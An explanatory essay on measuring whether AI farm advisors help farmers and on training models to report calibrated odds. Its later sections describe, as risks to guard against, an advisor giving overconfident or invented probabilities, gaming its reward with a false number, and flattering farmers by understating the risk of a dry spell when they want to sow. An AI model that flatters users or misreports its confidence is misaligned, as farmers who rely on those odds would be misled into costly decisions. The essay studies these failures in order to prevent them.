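A single season of a randomized trial can't establish what an advisor's forecasts are worth on average, as Aitken and colleagues prove (Proposition 3). In such a trial, the operator gives the advisor to some villages and compares their profits with those of others. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, farmers pay for precautions and no flood comes. The trial will measure the cost of the precautions without their benefit. Adding farmers makes the estimate more precise, but it still describes only a year without a flood. The profit figures from Telangana have the same limitation.

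Even over many seasons, profit can give the wrong answer, because a forecast can lower a risk-averse farmer's average income and still leave the farmer better off (Proposition 4). Aitken and colleagues use the example of drought insurance:

| Income | No drought | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Without insurance | 100 | 0 |
| With insurance | 81 | 16 |

A trial that measures income can find slight harm from a forecast that helped the farmer. In a hypothetical case, a farmer's utility is the square root of income, so a loss hurts more when income is low. Drought comes one year in ten. Without a forecast, the farmer is better off not insuring, and has an average income of 90 and an average utility of 9. A forecast rules out drought in eight years out of ten and puts the risk at 50% in the other two, so the farmer insures only in those two. Average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but average utility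 rises from 9 to 9.3.

Aitken and colleagues recommend measuring decisions instead. If a farmer was going to sow and then waits because of a calibrated forecast, waiting must have been the better choice given the new odds. So at least as many farmers can expect to benefit as are expected to change a decision after one forecast (Proposition 5). The number who can expect to benefit may be larger, because a farmer who wouldn't change anything this year might do so after next year's forecast.

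Decisions are also easier to measure than their effects. A forecast can affect the harvest only through what the farmer does, while pests, prices and storms add random variation. So for any statistical test based on payoffs, there is a test based on decisions that is at least as reliable (Proposition 6). This assumes that researchers record decisions perfectly, so they should visit fields to check sowing dates and areas instead of asking farmers whether the forecast was useful.

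The argument depends on farmers understanding the forecast, and on the forecast being calibrated and including what farmers assume it includes. An overconfident advisor also changes decisions. If it reports a 78% chance of continued rain as "the rains will continue", the farmer with no other income may sow everything even though waiting is the better choice. A count of changed decisions would wrongly include this farmer among those who benefited. The propositions also cover only forecasts, while an AI advisor can change decisions by recommending an action. A count of changed decisions is therefore good evidence only for an advisor that has already passed the tests of its odds, wording and advice.

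A field trial can guard against this problem by checking whether farmers change their decisions in the right direction. Before the season, researchers can ask each farmer what odds would make them wait. After a 22% forecast, more of the farmers who answered about 17% should hold back seed, and more of those who answered about 27% should sow. An overconfident advisor would push both groups towards sowing. Researchers should analyze the groups separately, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average, as they did in Telangana.

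## How to train an AI to convey uncertainty this way

An advisor that gets its odds, wording or advice wrong needs better instructions, better tools or more training. Training is the hardest to get right, because the usual methods reward confident answers whether or not the confidence is justified.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give useful answers. Errors begin in the first stage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of those facts appear only once in the training text, developers should expect the model to get at least 20% of them wrong after the first stage. The time a locally sold fungicide takes to become rainfast is probably such a fact.

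Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that. Suppose the model's best guess at the fungicide's drying time has a 40% chance of being right. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing averages 0.4 points and "I don't know" scores zero. Even an unlikely guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

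They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper lists two, but its formula gives three). A guess with a 40% chance of being right then earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better reply. An operator could set the target at 90% for pesticide doses and 50% for facts where a mistake is less dangerous. A model that is 80% sure would then answer a question about drying time but look up a dose.

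Human ratings can also discourage a model from expressing doubt. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two replies and train a reward model to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one such reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and statements with added doubt −1.86. The human raters had tended to reject replies that expressed doubt. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the replies they rejected than in the ones they chose.

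*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added random confidence scores to replies and found that reward models tended to favor replies with high scores. The problem persisted in *One Bias After Another* (2026), where reward models were 22.6% less accurate on average at picking the correct answer when that answer expressed uncertainty. A correction tested in the same study led the reward models to rate uncertain answers more favorably when their own judgment was wrong, while still favoring direct answers when it was right.

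"A dry spell follows in 22 out of 100 seasons like this" is a precise statement about the weather, but a reward model could penalize it as a hedge. An operator that trains a farm advisor with an uncorrected reward model may therefore teach it to leave out the odds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. When OpenAI announced a revision, it said that models should help users make their own best decisions and should clarify assumptions and uncertain details. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence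 than it has.

These aims don't guarantee that a farm advisor will give honest odds. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an outside commentary, "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline in the Model Spec, and OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of its guidelines. An operator that tells the model to "give short, decisive answers" could therefore switch off the behavior by accident. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, but an operator would still need to test its own advisor with its own instructions in place.

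### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect to improve its score by stating a probability it doesn't believe. The Brier score is proper because any gap between the stated chance and the true one adds the square of that gap to the average penalty. If the true chance of rain is 70%, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 95% gives 0.21 + 0.25² ≈ 0.27. The advisor that exaggerates gets a smaller penalty when it rains, but the larger penalty on the 30% of occasions when it stays dry outweighs that gain.

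This incentive would disappear if the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% would then have an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 100% would have an average penalty of only 0.30. A model trained on that penalty would learn to call every likely event certain.

### Rewarding honest confidence

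In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99, and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.9² = −0.81.

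The point for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both parts, an answer that has a chance *s* of being right, stated with honest confidence, earns

s − s(1 − s) = s²

on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

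Not every proper scoring rule works here. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can reward wrong answers. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on 20,000 questions that came with passages of text. For two-thirds of the questions, some or all of the passages needed to answer had been removed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

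| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 40% | 53 | 40 |
| Trained on right or wrong only | 63% | 37 | 46 |
| Same model, told to analyze its uncertainty | 62% | 34 | 39 |
| Trained with the Brier penalty | 62% | 3 | 21 |

The Brier penalty made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's confidence also became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. When a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, the correct answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time with the penalty, compared with about half the time after ordinary training.

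An error of 21 points on other subjects is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A farm operator shouldn't assume that a model trained on trivia or mathematics will give reliable confidence estimates for spray doses.

### Rewarding what the reader comes to believe

A model can state its confidence honestly and still mislead, if people misread the reply. Band and colleagues therefore based the reward on the reader's forecast. Their method has two stages:

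1. The model writes several answers to the same question. Another model summarizes them, turning agreement into confidence. If nine answers in ten name the same band, the summary gives that name about 90%. The researchers then train the original model to write such summaries directly.
2. The model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to put probabilities on the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

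The logarithm is safe in this case because the model's reward increases only when the reader puts more probability on the truth. A deliberately wrong paragraph would get a very low reward.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B, another small model, with human readers told to ignore what they already knew. The readers' forecasts had a calibration error of 40 points when they used text from a version trained only for accuracy, and 12 points when they used text from the version trained with the two-stage method. About 60% of their top answers were correct in both cases. The first stage alone reduced the error to 16 points, so an operator that can't run reinforcement learning could still get most of the improvement.

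The method did less well on unfamiliar material, such as biomedical questions, where simulated readers still had a calibration error of 34 points. Farmers also differ from the human readers in the experiment because they know their own fields and have good reason to use that knowledge.

### Training and correcting hedging words

For facts about crops and products, an advisor may need phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" as well as numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how confident thousands of sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. They used the ratings to train a small program that scores a hedged sentence on the same scale. On their test sentences, its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.

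That comparison probably makes hedges look clearer than they are. The researchers discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings, keeping those close to the average of their most careful raters. They also acknowledge that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%.

Tao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, taking the confidence levels from the model's own answers rather than from the human ratings. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions, measured how far the ten agreed, and trained the model on sentences written to express that level of confidence. On one set of questions, this cut the calibration error from 44 points to 28. On a harder set, the error fell only from 78 to 76, while telling the original model to hedge when unsure brought it down to 72.

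Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. Their system works as follows:

1. It estimates confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. It adjusts that estimate using earlier answers that graders marked right or wrong.
3. It searches a list of hedging phrases for the five that readers would take to mean about the same level of confidence.
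4. A language model rewrites the answer with those phrases as a guide.

When the method started from agreement among samples, it reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% on average across three sets of questions. When the researchers took the adjustment from a different set of questions, the error still fell by 30% to 62%. The method also did better than telling models to hedge. However, three small language models, not people, judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The researchers had checked these judges against human ratings from Tao and colleagues.

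For a farm advisor, this approach suits claims about drying time better than weather probabilities. An advisor that has retrieved a 22% chance of a dry spell doesn't need to find a phrase that sounds like 22%. Sampling 20 answers to every question also takes a lot of compute, and the operator would need a separate list of phrases for each language.

### Calibrating for decisions

Some errors in a probability matter more to farmers than others. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced decision calibration, which requires that the losses people expect from a forecast match, on average, the losses they incur when they act on it. A forecast can fail this test even when the farmer chooses correctly. If an advisor gives a 5% chance of a dry spell when the true chance is 10%, a risk-neutral farmer in the planting example is still right to sow but expects $480 a hectare instead of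 $460.

This standard needs less data when there are many possible outcomes but few choices. A forecast of when the rains will start may give five probabilities, one for each of the next four weeks and one for later. Even if each probability is a multiple of 10%, there are 1,001 possible combinations, far too many to check against a few decades of records. But if farmers choose only among sowing now, sowing part of the field, and waiting, the amount of data needed depends on those three choices.

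*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) supports training with simulated farmers whose thresholds vary widely. It uses an earlier result that any decision with limited gains and losses is equivalent to a weighted mix of simple decisions, each with a V-shaped payoff and a single threshold. For a yes-or-no event such as a dry spell, a wide range of thresholds therefore also covers more complicated choices, such as what share of a field to sow. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to losses that don't rise in a straight line with the outcome, such as crop losses from too little or too much rain.

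### What fine-tuning has done for farm advice

The farm-advice study by Singh and colleagues shows that fine-tuning can teach a small model far more of the facts that experts want in an answer. In their system, one model lists the facts and another turns the list into a friendly reply with safety precautions. Four agronomists compared 308 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini in 66% of cases.

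The fine-tuned model's answers were more complete, but the share of their facts that matched the experts' list fell from 64% to 53%. Singh and colleagues think this is acceptable because leaving out a precaution is more dangerous than adding a slightly inaccurate recommendation. That is reasonable for safety precautions, but a wrong dose could be worse than no dose, and farmers cannot tell which facts are doubtful.

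Nothing in the training taught the model to express doubt. The researchers trained it to give precise values instead of hedged ranges and removed facts that lacked details such as dose or timing. Precision is right for a fertilizer dose that experts agree on, but it could make the model too definite about dates that depend on the weather. Harvest timing was its weakest topic, with an average score of 45% for completeness and correctness combined, compared with 61% for irrigation. The score for vegetable harvest timing was 23%. The researchers explain that fixed facts can't capture the best harvest date well because it depends on the variety, the weather and the market.

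More training data didn't always help. When trained on about 12,000 expert-checked answers, the model gave 50% of the expected facts. It gave only 24% when trained on 62,000 examples from mixed sources, and 44% with 130,000. An operator with a limited budget should probably pay for expert checking before generating more examples.

Singh and colleagues didn't compare fine-tuning with looking facts up in documents. They also didn't measure calibration, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning makes an advisor more honest about uncertainty.

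### How far instructions and tools can go

An operator should try careful instructions and a reliable forecast tool before training a model. With the tool, the language model doesn't have to estimate the weather, and ordinary software can insert the retrieved number into the reply.

Instructions alone have mixed results. Tao and colleagues gave models difficult questions and told them to hedge when unsure. Calibration error fell from 54 points to 20 for Claude Sonnet 4, but stayed at about 47 for GPT-5. Band and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to give probabilities reduced its error only from 22 points to 21, while showing it eight examples of well-hedged answers reduced it to 12. The much smaller model they had trained scored 11. Good examples may therefore be enough for an operator that uses a strong commercial model.

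Training is worthwhile when the advisor keeps failing the same scenarios despite clear instructions and examples, or when a small model has to serve millions of farmers cheaply. It could also help in a language where the model reports numbers badly. But training can damage other abilities. When Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned their mathematics model on 500 examples of how to discuss uncertainty, its calibration improved, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 51% to 44%.

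### A proposed recipe

The recipe below is an untested proposal that combines these methods. It uses past weather to calibrate the weather forecast, and separately trains the language model to convey that forecast and apply it to the situation of the farmer in the conversation.

1. Collect forecasts from past seasons exactly as forecasters issued them, with their dates, areas and definitions. Include late, missing and outdated forecasts, because the advisor will meet all of these in use. A forecast recalculated later with better data could make the advisor's task look too easy.
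2. Calibrate the probabilities against rain gauges, keeping some whole seasons aside for testing.
3. Create simulated farmers with different incomes, seed stocks, costs of waiting and ways of asking. Software calculates each farmer's best choice.
4. Let the language model hold the conversation, fetch the forecast and reply.
5. Have a simulated listener read the reply and state the chance of a dry spell. Base this listener on the answers of real farmers who heard similar messages in the same language.
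6. Reward the reply for using the source faithfully, for leaving the listener with the right probability, and for leading to a good decision.
7. Train confidence in farm facts separately, using expert-checked answers and the reward from Damani and colleagues.

One possible reward for the weather part is

reward = F − 10(r − p)² − D/100.

*F* is 1 if the reply gives the retrieved number with the right event, place and dates, and 0 if it doesn't. *p* is the forecast probability, and *r* is the listener's answer. *D* is what the farmer loses compared with the best choice, in guaranteed dollars per hectare. The weights of 10 and 1/100 are only starting values.

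Take the farmer with one hectare and no other income, when the forecast gives a 22% chance of a dry spell. The best plan is to sow about a third now, which is worth a guaranteed $386. Suppose the advisor gives the odds correctly and recommends that plan, and the listener then puts the chance at 25%. The reward is

1 − 10 × (0.25 − 0.22)² − 0/100 = 0.99.

The table compares other replies, using invented listener answers. It assumes that the farmer follows a recommendation if the reply gives one, and otherwise makes the best choice for the odds they think they heard.

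| Reply | F | Listener's answer | Loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "22 in 100. Sow about a third now." | 1 | 25% | $0 | 0.99 |
| "22 in 100. Sow everything now." | 1 | 25% | $35 | 0.64 |
| "A dry spell is possible. Ask an expert." | 0 | 40% | $6 | −0.38 |
| "The rains will continue. Sow everything today." | 0 | 5% | $35 | −0.64 |

The evasive reply does better than the overconfident one here because it leads this farmer to wait, which is nearly the best choice. For the neighbour with a shop, who should sow everything, the evasive reply would earn −0.53 and the overconfident one −0.29. Training on only one kind of farmer could therefore teach the model to be evasive or overconfident with everyone.

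*F* needs a large weight because the other two terms can reward a false number. If listeners tend to hear 22% as 30%, the model could bring their answer closer to 22% by saying 15%. That would gain at most 10 × 0.08² ≈ 0.06 points, but the model would lose the full point for faithful reporting. The better remedy is to state the true number and word the text around it more clearly.

### How the training could go wrong

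**Remembering past weather.** If a model's training data shows that 2023 was dry in a certain district, a reward based on the actual weather would teach it to give high odds of a dry season in 2023 regardless of the forecast. This would score well in training but wouldn't help with future seasons. The proposed reward avoids this problem by comparing the listener's answer with the forecast instead of the outcome. The operator can test this by changing the forecast in a past case from 22% to 8%. The model should then give 8%, even if that season had a well-known drought.

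Comparing replies with the forecast also protects against luck when the training data cover too few seasons. Suppose they contain 20 independent seasons in which the forecast correctly gave a 22% chance of a dry spell. The share that turned dry would typically differ from 22% by about nine points. A model trained directly on the outcomes could learn to report 13% or 31%, and thousands of extra conversations about the same seasons wouldn't correct it. The operator can add invented forecasts from 1% to 99% to give the model practice in reporting numbers, since this skill doesn't depend on real weather.

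A model rewarded for expressing doubt may start to do so everywhere, and a farmer on the phone would soon stop listening. When asked which book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, Band and colleagues' trained model gave *Treasure Island* 75% and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%. Its paragraph on tanagers, a kind of bird, had a phrase about confidence in nearly every sentence.

The Brier penalty discourages some unnecessary hedging. If the model assigns 50% confidence to claims that are right 95% of the time, its average penalty per claim is 0.45² ≈ 0.20 points higher than if it had assigned 95%. The operator should also check that hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones.

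Training a model to give odds in every conversation may teach it to invent them when the forecast tool fails. Some training cases should therefore have no forecast or base rate, and in those cases *F* should be 1 only if the reply gives no weather probability. In the live service, software can check each weather percentage against the retrieved data before the farmer sees it, and block any that don't match.

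**Telling farmers what they hope to hear.** A farmer who has already hired workers for tomorrow may give a high rating to an advisor that says the rains will continue. If the operator uses such ratings as a reward, the model may learn to understate the odds that the rains will stop when a farmer sounds eager to sow. Farmers' ratings can help improve politeness and clarity, but they shouldn't affect the reward for the odds or the recommendation.

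To check for this, the operator can run pairs of conversations that differ only in what the farmer hopes for. Adding "I really want to sow tomorrow" should not change the odds or the advice. If the farmer instead says "I can get workers only tomorrow," the advice may change because waiting would mean losing the workers, but the AI should still put the chance of a dry spell at 22 in 100.

During training, the advisor may learn wording that the simulated listener understands but farmers don't. Band and colleagues found that simulated and human readers gave similar results on trivia questions, but that is weak evidence that they would also do so for advice spoken in Telugu or Swahili. The operator should regularly play new replies to real farmers during training and ask what chance they understood each reply to give. If their answers differ from the simulated listener's, the operator should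 retrain the listener before training the advisor further.
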